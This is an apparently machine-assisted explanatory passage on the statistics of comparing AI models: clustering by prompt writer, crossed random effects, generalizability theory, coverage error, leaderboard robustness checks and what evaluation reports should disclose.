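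The writers should come from the groups whose questions the target mix covers. Twenty colleagues from one office may share the same interests and habits, so their agreement is weak evidence about anyone else. An AI model counts as one writer however many prompts it produces, and two versions of the same model may be too similar to count as two. People who draft their prompts with the same chatbot are also less independent of each other, so the instructions should forbid this or ask them to report it.

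The evaluator then draws each writer's topics at random from the target mix. If 30% of the mix is coding, about 30% of each writer's topics should be coding. When writers choose their own topics, the evaluator can't separate the writer's effect from the topic's. If only one person writes about tax law and model B does badly there, B may be weak on tax law or only on that person's way of asking about it.

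Fully random assignment can produce unrealistic prompts on specialised subjects, because a programmer may have little idea what a tax lawyer would ask. The evaluator can instead recruit at least two tax lawyers and divide the tax topics between them at random. This resembles the German survey, where each area had more than one interviewer but no interviewer covered the whole country.

Prompt writers should not know which models are being compared, so that they cannot target known weaknesses. They also should not test drafts on those models, because doing so could bring back the bias of adversarial filtering. Judges should not know which model wrote each answer, although a model's style may reveal it.

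Before any model answers, the evaluator should settle the prompts, the scoring rules and the grounds for removing a faulty prompt. Some faults, such as a question having two right answers, will appear only later. Someone who hasn't seen the scores should decide whether to remove those prompts. Otherwise, the evaluator may look for faults mainly in the prompts that their preferred model failed.

Every model gets the same prompts under the same conditions, each in a new conversation. Some models may ask what a prompt means. Schober and Conrad's results suggest that refusing to explain can make answers less accurate, but improvised explanations could help one model more than another. The writers can instead prepare answers to likely questions and give the same reply to any model that asks. The records should include the writer and topic of every prompt, since the analysis depends on them.

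### An example with 500 prompts

Suppose an evaluator can use up to 500 prompts to compare models A and B, with scores from 0 to 1. The average gap between the models' scores varies from writer to writer with a standard deviation of 0.10. Among prompts by the same writer, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.50. These invented figures illustrate how the number of writers affects the result.

With *W* writers and *N* prompts in total, divided equally, the standard error of the average gap is

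$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{N}}$$

where σ_w is the standard deviation between writers and σ_p the standard deviation between prompts of one writer. For 20 writers with 25 prompts each, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{20} + \frac{0.50^2}{500}} = 0.032$$

For 2 writers with 250 prompts each, it gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{2} + \frac{0.50^2}{500}} = 0.074$$

An evaluator who ignores who wrote each prompt and treats all 500 prompts as independent gets about 0.023 in both cases. That is somewhat too small with 20 writers and less than a third of the correct value with 2 writers.

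The survey formula gives the same answer. Here ρ is the variance between writers divided by the total variance of the gap, 0.01/(0.01 + 0.25), or about 0.038. With 25 prompts per writer, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.038 = 1.92. Multiplying 0.023 by its square root, 1.39, gives a standard error of 0.032. With 250 prompts per writer, the design effect is 10.6 and the standard error is again 0.074.

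| Writers | Prompts each | Standard error | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 0.074 | 10.6 | 47 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.050 | 4.8 | 104 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.039 | 2.9 | 173 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.032 | 1.9 | 260 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.026 | 1.3 | 371 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.023 | 1.0 | 500 |

If model A is better than model B by an average of 5 points across all possible writers, B will still come out ahead in about 25% of tests with 2 writers and 6% of tests with 20. More prompts from the same 2 writers would hardly help, because even with an unlimited number the standard error would not fall below 0.071, or 7.1 points.

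New writers cost money, because someone has to find and brief them. If recruiting a writer costs as much as *c* prompts, the number of prompts per writer that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is

$$m = \frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_w}\sqrt{c}$$

In the example, σ_p/σ_w is 5. If recruiting a writer costs as much as 25 prompts, each writer should write 25 prompts. If it costs only as much as 4 prompts, each writer should write 10, and the evaluator should recruit more writers.

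A simple way to analyse such a test is to calculate A's average lead for each writer and treat these averages as the data. With 20 writers, the 95% interval around the overall lead would typically be about ±0.07. With 2 writers, it would typically be about ±0.94, which is useless when the lead can only range from −1 to 1. The interval is wide because two averages give very little information about how much writers in general differ.

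Even 20 writers give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation between writers. If the estimate were 0.10, a 95% interval for the true value would run from about 0.04 to 0.18. Survey researchers have the same problem with interviewers. Groves and Magilavy, in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, examined nine surveys and found that estimates of ρ were unstable even with 30 to 40 interviewers. They got steadier figures by combining estimates from many questions and surveys. An evaluator who runs the same kind of test every few months could combine estimates in the same way.

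### The fixed-effect fallacy

Statisticians call a factor such as writers, topics or judges *fixed* if the conclusion concerns only the ones in the test, and *random* if those represent a larger group. Treating the 500 prompts as independent amounts to treating the writers as fixed. The small standard error then measures the uncertainty about how A and B would do on more questions from the same writers, and shouldn't be applied to questions in general.

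The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In experiments on language, researchers treated the participants as a sample of all people but treated the words on their list as if there were no others. A significant result meant that new participants would probably react to those words in the same way, but it might not hold for other words. In 2012 Judd, Westfall and Kenny warned social psychologists about the same mistake with experimental materials such as photographs of faces.

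The fallacy produces many false findings. Suppose A and B are equally good across all possible writers. A test at the usual 5% level should then produce a false winner 5% of the time. With the numbers from the example, an analysis that ignores the writers would produce one 16% of the time with 20 writers and 55% of the time with 2. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated language experiments and found error rates of this size. In extreme cases, the rate was at least ten times the intended one.

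Error bars on AI benchmarks often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) lists several examples, including MLE-bench and PaperBench, whose error bars reflect only how much a model's score changes when it repeats the same tasks. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents working at a command line, using 22,198 attempts by 17 models. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Models far apart in the ranking may still differ clearly.

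*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for treating related observations as independent. Lin recommends reporting the number of groups in the data and how similar the observations within a group are. The standard corrections are unreliable when there are few groups, so Lin advises using versions designed for that case.

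The more general remedy is a model with crossed random effects, which estimates several sources of variation at once. In a test where every writer covers every topic and every judge scores every answer, the standard error of the gap is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{N}}$$

where *T* is the number of topics, *J* the number of judges, and σ_t and σ_j measure how much the gap varies between them. (The full model also has terms for combinations, such as a writer who is unusual only on one topic.)

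The evaluator must decide which factors to treat as random. Suppose the 20 writers each cover 10 topics, and the gap also varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the 10 topics are a sample of many possible ones, this variation raises the standard error from 0.032 to 0.045. If they are all the topics the comparison is meant to cover, with shares fixed in advance, the standard error stays at 0.032. The writers should usually count as random, since few readers care only about how a model does on questions from those 20 people.

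### Generalizability theory

Psychologists developed generalizability theory to estimate how well a score would hold under other, equally acceptable conditions. In this theory, a *facet* is a source of variation, such as writers, topics or judges. A generalizability study, or G-study, collects crossed data and estimates how much variance each facet contributes. A decision study, or D-study, then uses these estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be. The table of writers above is a small D-study.

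For a ranking of models, the theory's main measure is the generalizability coefficient. It is the share of the variation in the models' average scores that comes from real differences between them:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_{\text{models}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{models}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

The error term includes only variation that can change the order of the models, so a writer whose questions are equally hard for all of them adds nothing to it. Suppose the evaluator in the example compares many models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The coefficient is then 0.83 with 20 writers and 0.48 with 2. With 2 writers, more than half of the variation between the models' scores would be error.

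*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the theory to linguists who use AI models to mark language learners' work. In the worked example, three models mark 120 short requests to a professor. They use four versions of the marking instructions and mark each request five times with each version. The marks are simulated with known amounts of variation, so the results illustrate the method and don't measure any real model.

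When the same model marked the same requests again with the same instructions, the reliability of its marks was about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the reliability of a single mark was only 0.74 once Kishore counted differences between models and instructions as error. Marking five times raised it to 0.78, while four marks from two models, each using two versions of the instructions, raised it to 0.88. An evaluator who sees stable results from repeated runs could therefore still get a different result by changing the marking model or the instructions.

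In the simulated marks, Kishore also made the models reward longer answers more than human markers did. Neither the coefficient nor the usual checks of agreement with human markers revealed this bias, because all three models shared it. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between human and model marks with the length of the answers. The coefficient can therefore be high because the markers agree on something the test was not supposed to measure.

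Variance estimates can be very imprecise when a facet has few levels. In the tutorial, the estimated variance between the three models was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A D-study based on such an estimate can be very inaccurate. Kishore suggests adding more versions of the instructions, which takes few resources, and treating the models as fixed if there are only a few. Treating them as fixed raised the coefficient of the largest single-run design from 0.93 to 0.98, but only because the claim then covered just those three models.

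The interactions can be large in real crossed data. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores of seven models on 15 benchmarks in dozens of languages. On benchmarks of knowledge and understanding, 67% of the variance came from some models being better in general. On reasoning benchmarks, the largest part, 46%, came from particular models doing well or badly on particular benchmarks. Different teams made the benchmarks, much as different writers make prompts, but the benchmarks also differ in subject and format. The reasoning group mixed school mathematics with commonsense questions, so the interaction between models and prompt writers would probably account for much less than 46% if the writers all covered the same topics.

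### Error that more data doesn't reduce

Messing applied generalizability theory to tests that use AI judges. In the results on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that accounted for the choice of judge and wording. The correct confidence intervals were therefore about two to three times as wide.

The safety data came from AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Three judges scored 141 responses from four models. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average safety score, and disagreements about particular responses for another 17%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% by itself and 12% in combination with particular judges.

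The judges' share is so large partly because there were only three of them. Averaging divides the variation between responses by 141 but the variation between judges by only 3. If two people wrote 250 prompts each, differences between the writers would dominate the error for the same reason. Messing did not vary who wrote the prompts, so we can't tell from the study how large that effect is in practice.

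These figures also concern the average safety score. They overstate the error in a comparison between models because they include judges' strictness that affects every model equally. Messing's analysis doesn't measure whether judges are stricter with some models than with others. Its corrections suit a claim such as "94% of the responses were safe" better than a claim that one model is safer than another.

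A second experiment shows why collecting more data can make error bars less trustworthy. Messing took 4,676 pairs of answers from Arena and had three AI judges score them with five versions of the instructions. With one judge and one version, a 95% interval based on 100 pairs contained the average over all the judges and versions about as often as it should. With 2,000 pairs, it did so only 78% of the time, because the extra pairs narrowed the interval around that judge's result, which differed slightly from the average. Intervals that allowed for the choice of judge and instructions contained the average at least 95% of the time.

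Averaging the scores from all three judges and five versions also raised agreement with human voters on the winner, from 67.0% of pairs with a single judge to 72.5%.

A pilot study can indicate where to spend the next part of the budget. On AILuminate, Messing's estimates imply that using three judges and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one version. Running every combination eight times would cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only another 5%. MMLU, the general knowledge test, needs no judge because it has an answer key. Its questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and their wording for 2.7%, so the recommended first step was to add questions.

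That 2.7% depends on which wordings count as the same question. Messing left out a fifth wording that didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, because many of their replies ran on and got cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%. Similarly, if one prompt writer misunderstands the task, the estimated difference between writers will mostly reflect that mistake, so the evaluator should read the prompts before testing any models.

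Developers can also inflate their scores by exploiting variation that averaging doesn't remove. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Arena before its launch. Messing calculated that a developer who entered 27 equally good versions and published only the highest-scoring one would gain about 10 Elo points with the usual number of human votes. The gain would be 41 points if a single AI judge with fixed instructions replaced the voters, because more votes from that judge wouldn't average out its quirks. With three judges and five versions of the instructions, the gain would fall to 7 points. A test whose questions all come from one writer has the same weakness, because a developer could try many versions of a model and publish the one that happened to suit those questions.

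### Questions that nobody wrote

All of these methods estimate how much results differ between the writers, topics and judges in the test. They can't correct for a kind of question that no writer asked, a problem survey researchers call coverage error. If all 20 writers are office workers and none asks the questions a nurse would, the standard error will be the same whether A is good or bad at nurses' questions. Messing similarly points out that a safety test that leaves out coded hate speech will give precise but incomplete estimates.

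Suppose model A leads model B by 5 points on the questions the writers asked, but a fifth of the target mix consists of questions that none of them thought of, and B leads by 30 points on those. Over the whole mix, A's lead is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2 points, so B is better. Doubling the number of similar writers would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong winner. Weighting can't help either, because it can only give more influence to questions that were asked.

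The possible damage depends on the share of the target mix that is missing. Let *g* be the measured gap on a scale from −1 to 1, and *u* the missing share. The true gap must lie between

$$(1-u)\,g - u \quad\text{and}\quad (1-u)\,g + u$$

If model A leads by 5 points on a test that is missing a fifth of the target mix of questions, the true gap could be anywhere from −16 to +24 points. A is certain to be ahead only if the missing questions make up less than about 5% of the target mix. Results on the missing questions will rarely be that extreme, but the test contains no evidence about them.

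Writers with similar backgrounds can all overlook the same thing, so their agreement doesn't show that the list of prompts is complete. Olson and colleagues note that interviewers can bias answers even when ρ is small, because ρ measures only how much interviewers differ from one another. To look for missing questions, an evaluator can compare the prompts with a sample of real requests, or ask people from each group in the target mix what the list leaves out. It is best to do this before finalizing the prompts. If the evaluator finds a gap later, they can commission new prompts from several writers to fill it and give those prompts to every model.

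## Checking whether a ranking survives other questions

Someone who receives a finished comparison can still find out how much the winner depends on the questions. The checks below need every model's score on every prompt, not just the averages, along with each prompt's text, topic and writer. The judge and the rating method should stay the same throughout, because Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* reports that different rating methods can rank models differently on the same votes.

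### Results by slice

Recomputing the gap between two models separately for each topic shows whether a different mix of topics could reverse their ranking. If model A leads on every topic, no reweighting of those topics will put model B ahead.

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to its topics. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labelled the questions in 54 benchmarks one by one, and 65.1% of the English questions fell outside their benchmark's advertised subjects. For example, ToolBench, a test of using software tools, includes questions about old basketball rosters. An AI model can do the labelling, though the paper's classifier got the subject right only 87.1% of the time.

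The same paper tested 15 open-weight models, and 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Among pairs with overall scores within 5 points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the typical gap within a subject was 4.7 points.

Slices can also group prompts by difficulty, but if the "hard" slice consists of prompts that model A failed, A will do badly on it by construction. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) avoids this by sorting prompts into ten difficulty levels according to their average score across all the models.

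### Reweighting to another mix

If A leads in some slices and trails in others, the reader can calculate which mix would reverse the ranking. Suppose a test has 4,000 prompts, 40% of them on coding. A leads by 12 points on coding and trails by 4 on everything else, so its overall lead is 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points. If coding made up a share *s* of the prompts, A's lead would be

$$12s - 4(1 - s) = 16s - 4$$

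This is zero when *s* is 0.25, so B wins if coding makes up less than a quarter of the prompts.

Whether such a share is plausible depends on the user. A hospital's staff may ask almost no coding questions, in which case B would lead by nearly 4 points. At a software firm, 60% of prompts might be about coding, and A would lead by 5.6 points. On Arena, where about 30% of prompts are about coding, A would lead by only 0.8 points.

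The break-even share is also an estimate. If the gap varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 50 points, a 95% interval for the break-even share runs from about 14% to 35%. A's lead is statistically significant at the test's share of 40%, but neither model is clearly ahead at Arena's share of 30%.

With more than two slices, a quick measure of safety is the smallest share of prompts that would have to move from A's best slice to its worst to produce a tie:

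$$\delta = \frac{G}{g_{\max} - g_{\min}}$$

Here *G* is A's overall lead, and the denominator is the difference between its leads in the best and worst slices. The formula assumes that the best slice contains at least a share δ of all prompts. In the example, δ is 2.4/16, or 15% of all prompts, which would reduce coding from 40% to 25%.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) gives a related result for users who change their questions after switching models. The larger the gap between two models on the same prompts, the more those questions would have to change to reverse the ranking. A small lead on a buyer's old requests may therefore disappear once staff get used to the new model.

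Reweighting a test's questions often leaves the ranking of models unchanged. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the 57 subjects of MMLU, the general knowledge test, using published results for 15 models. This changed the models' scores but not their ranking. One reason may be that all the subjects use the same multiple-choice format.

### Leaving out one source at a time

The next check is to remove each writer's prompts in turn and recompute the result. If a writer supplied a share *s* of the prompts and A leads by *g* on them, A's lead without that writer is

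$$\frac{G - s\,g}{1 - s}$$

Suppose A leads by 2 points overall, but by 30 points on the tenth of the prompts that one person wrote. Without that person's prompts, A trails by about 1 point. The reader should look at those prompts. They may be faulty, or their writer may be the only nurse on the team, in which case they belong in the test and the evaluator needs more nurses to write prompts. The check can't detect a habit that all the writers share, and if there are only a few writers, a lead may still be uncertain even if it remains whichever writer's prompts are removed.

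Leaving out one model at a time is another useful check on a leaderboard, because a model's Bradley–Terry strength depends on its opponents. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tried this on 57,477 Arena votes covering 64 models. Removing the most influential model, which had taken part in 6.2% of the votes, changed the rank of 28 others, one of them by ten places. Leaderboard operators regularly retire models, so rankings can change this way without new votes.

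### Removing near-duplicates

To check whether a lead comes from one repeated question, the reader can group prompts with nearly the same text and count each group once, using its average score. In the earlier example, counting the 20 questions that depended on one trick as a single question turned A's 2-point lead into a 9-point deficit.

Repeated questions should stay in the prompt set if the target users also repeat them. Otherwise, the reader should either decide how similar two prompts must be to count as repeats before seeing how removing them changes the ranking, or report the ranking for several similarity thresholds.

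### The smallest set that changes the leader

The last check is to find the fewest prompts or votes whose removal would put another model first. With simple wins and losses, counting is enough to find that number. If A wins 255 of 500 prompts and B wins the other 245, removing 11 of A's wins puts B ahead.

A Bradley–Terry leaderboard is harder to check because votes involving other models also affect the gap between the top two. Trying every set is impractical, since there are about 1.65 billion ways to choose just two votes from 57,477. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a shortcut for economics. They give each data point a weight *w*ₙ, which is 1 if the point stays and 0 if it goes, and calculate how strongly the result φ responds to each weight. Calling that response ψₙ, the result after some removals is approximately

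$$\phi(w) \approx \hat\phi + \sum_n (w_n - 1)\,\psi_n$$

where φ̂ is the result from all the data. For a leaderboard, φ is the leader's margin over a rival. The analyst removes the votes that support the margin most and then recalculates the ranking exactly.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied this method to several leaderboards. Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended it to adding votes and to reversing them, so that a win becomes a loss. These are the smallest numbers of changes that each team found to replace the top model:

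| Data | Votes | Removals (Huang) | Removals (Oyarhoseini) | Reversed votes (Oyarhoseini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,800 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Both teams refitted the rankings to confirm the changes, so the reversals are real. But the search is approximate and can miss a smaller set. The counts for WebDev Arena, 18 and 179, show how much the answer can depend on the method. Failing to find a small set is therefore only weak evidence that a ranking is stable.

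The two votes on Arena were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it above GPT-4-0125-preview, another GPT-4 version. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, labeled both votes atypical. But strong models sometimes lose to weak ones, and removing only one model's unlucky losses would be unfair to the other.

MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, needed far more removals. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and well-designed questions are the reason. MT-bench also compares only six models, so its top model had fewer close rivals.

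### Why close races are fragile

The share of votes that must be removed to reverse a ranking depends mainly on the size of the lead, however many votes there are. If A wins 5,050 of 10,000 votes against B, its lead is 1 point, about one standard error, and could easily be chance. If A wins 505,000 of a million votes, its lead is still 1 point but is now ten standard errors. In both cases, removing just over 1% of the votes, all of them wins for A, puts B ahead. Broderick and colleagues found more generally that a result can be statistically solid and still depend on a small share of the data if the effect is small compared with the variation between data points.

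These removals are also the worst possible ones. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the ranking barely moved. A stricter test, which required a model to overtake its neighbour by more than the margins of error, took 13 times as many changes on average.

Resampling better shows how much a ranking can change by chance when the questions change. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks with results for 173 models. They ranked the models again on 268 tasks drawn at random, allowing repeats, and did this 5,000 times. The two models that shared first place on the full test ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed model in 26.4%. The smaller draws are noisier than the full test, so these figures may understate the leaders' chances. By the paper's criterion,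 13 models belong in the top tier.

The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be inflated by luck. The paper estimates that the leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. In 2025 the record on this test rose 13 times, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

A fragile ranking can come from an unbiased test. If two models are equally good and the prompts match the target mix, one will usually lead by a little, and removing a few prompts will reverse the order. A biased test can also produce a ranking that doesn't change when a few prompts are removed. If 90% of the prompts are on coding and A is much better at coding, A's lead will survive the loss of hundreds of prompts. The result is still wrong for a firm that mostly writes letters, which only reweighting the prompts would reveal.

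Broderick and colleagues recommend treating fragile results as less likely to hold for a somewhat different population, rather than discarding them. For two models this close, a buyer can reasonably choose on price.

Huang and colleagues suggest making leaderboards more robust by filtering out uninformative prompts, and they note that subjective topics such as poetry may not separate the top models well. Removing poetry could make first place less likely to change, but the ranking would no longer apply to people who want poems.

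### Predicting a ranking for each prompt

Some slices have too few votes for a ranking of their own. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a system that Frick and colleagues trained to predict Arena votes, estimates rankings for them from votes on other prompts. They replaced a small language model's final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a strength for each of 130 ranked models, then trained the modified model on up to 1.5 million votes. The Bradley–Terry equation turns these strengths into the chance that one model beats another on a given prompt. To rank models on a set of prompts, such as a company's past requests, the software averages the predicted win rates and fits one ranking to them.

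Frick and colleagues measured the system's advantage over the ordinary leaderboard on 41,507 votes held out from training. They scored predictions with a loss that penalises confident mistakes, rather than by the share of votes predicted correctly. For maths prompts and Chinese prompts, the averaged ranking came close to the best achievable accuracy after 100 to 250 prompts, while an ordinary ranking needs thousands of votes to do the same.

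They also used the predictions to send each prompt to the model most likely to win. In a live test on Arena in January 2025, all four versions of this router beat the best single model, which scored 1364. The top version scored 1389. The advantage nearly vanished on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, where the best router scored 59.3 and the best single model 59.2. The router had learned what Arena's voters prefer, which helped little in choosing the model most likely to answer correctly.

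The system is trained only on past votes, so it can't rank a new model until people have voted on that model and someone has retrained the system. On subjects that Arena's visitors rarely raise, it has to extrapolate from other prompts. A hospital could use it to shortlist models, but should then test them on its own questions.

### A ranking for users who disagree

Averaging can also hide disagreement between people. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*, in which 60% of users rank them from *a* down to *f* and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. Bradley–Terry follows the majority's ranking, so someone who tries only the top three models will see *a*, *b* and *c*, the three that the minority likes least.

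They propose a ranking that satisfies a condition called local stability. Let *W*ₖ be the top *k* models. For every model *x* outside that group,

$$\Pr(\text{a user prefers } x \text{ to every model in } W_k) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

and this must hold for every *k*. In the example, 40% of users prefer *f* to all of the top three, which is more than a third, so the Bradley–Terry ranking fails. The order *a*, *b*, *f* passes at the top three.

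Ordinary vote totals aren't enough to detect the problem. The paper describes a second population that has the same result for every pair of models, but in which every user's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. A leaderboard needs several votes from each user to tell the two populations apart. The proposed method collects these votes and builds the ranking in rounds, each time adding models for the users whom the earlier choices serve badly.

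To test the method, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users with preferences based on Arena's 20 largest prompt categories. When users within a category largely agreed, the Bradley–Terry ranking of 20 models violated local stability for the top four and the top five. The new rankings met the condition for top groups of every size. This is better than the proven guarantee, which allows about 16/*k* of users to be dissatisfied with a group of *k* models. The guarantee rules out nothing for the top ten, because 16/10 is more than 100% of users.

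The simulation treats each category as a separate group of people, although the same person may ask about both code and poetry. The method also requires control over which models each user compares, so an operator can't apply it to votes already collected. A reader who sees *f* in third place still needs results by type of user or task to tell whether they belong to the 40% who would like it best.

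### One ranking or many

A single overall ranking uses all the votes, so its margins of error are narrower than those of a ranking based on only some of them. It also suits readers who don't yet know what they will use a model for, and it gives every seller the same target. But the best model overall may be a poor choice for a particular job.

Separate rankings serve buyers better, but they give sellers more results to choose from. Suppose ten equally good models compete on 53 topics, and luck decides first place on each. Each model then has a 99.6% chance of coming first on at least one topic, so almost every seller could truthfully advertise a first place that reflects only luck. Tools that let people assemble their own test sets also let a seller try many mixes and publish the one that most favors its model.

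A public leaderboard that publishes results for subsets of its prompts alongside its overall ranking should choose those subsets before seeing any scores. A seller who advertises a win on one subset should also give the model's overall rank and the number of subsets.

### What a report should disclose

Anyone who publishes a comparison should state:

- where the prompts came from, including the website, company log, writers or AI model that supplied them, and the dates they cover
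- who chose and worded the prompts, when they did so, and whether they had already seen any model's answers
- how many prompts they discarded and why, with each model's score on any that it had already answered
- the result for every slice, including those the winner lost, with the number of prompts and the margin of error

Developers should also report how many versions of their own model they tested, because Singh and colleagues showed that a company can test many privately and publish only the best.

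The scores for individual prompts are just as useful. The reanalysis of MMLU described above relied on a public file that records whether each model answered each question correctly. Evaluators who have to keep their prompts secret, to protect customers or to stop developers from training on them, can still publish the scores with codes for each prompt's topic, writer and group of near-duplicates. Readers could then run all five checks without seeing the questions, though they would have to trust the evaluator's labels.
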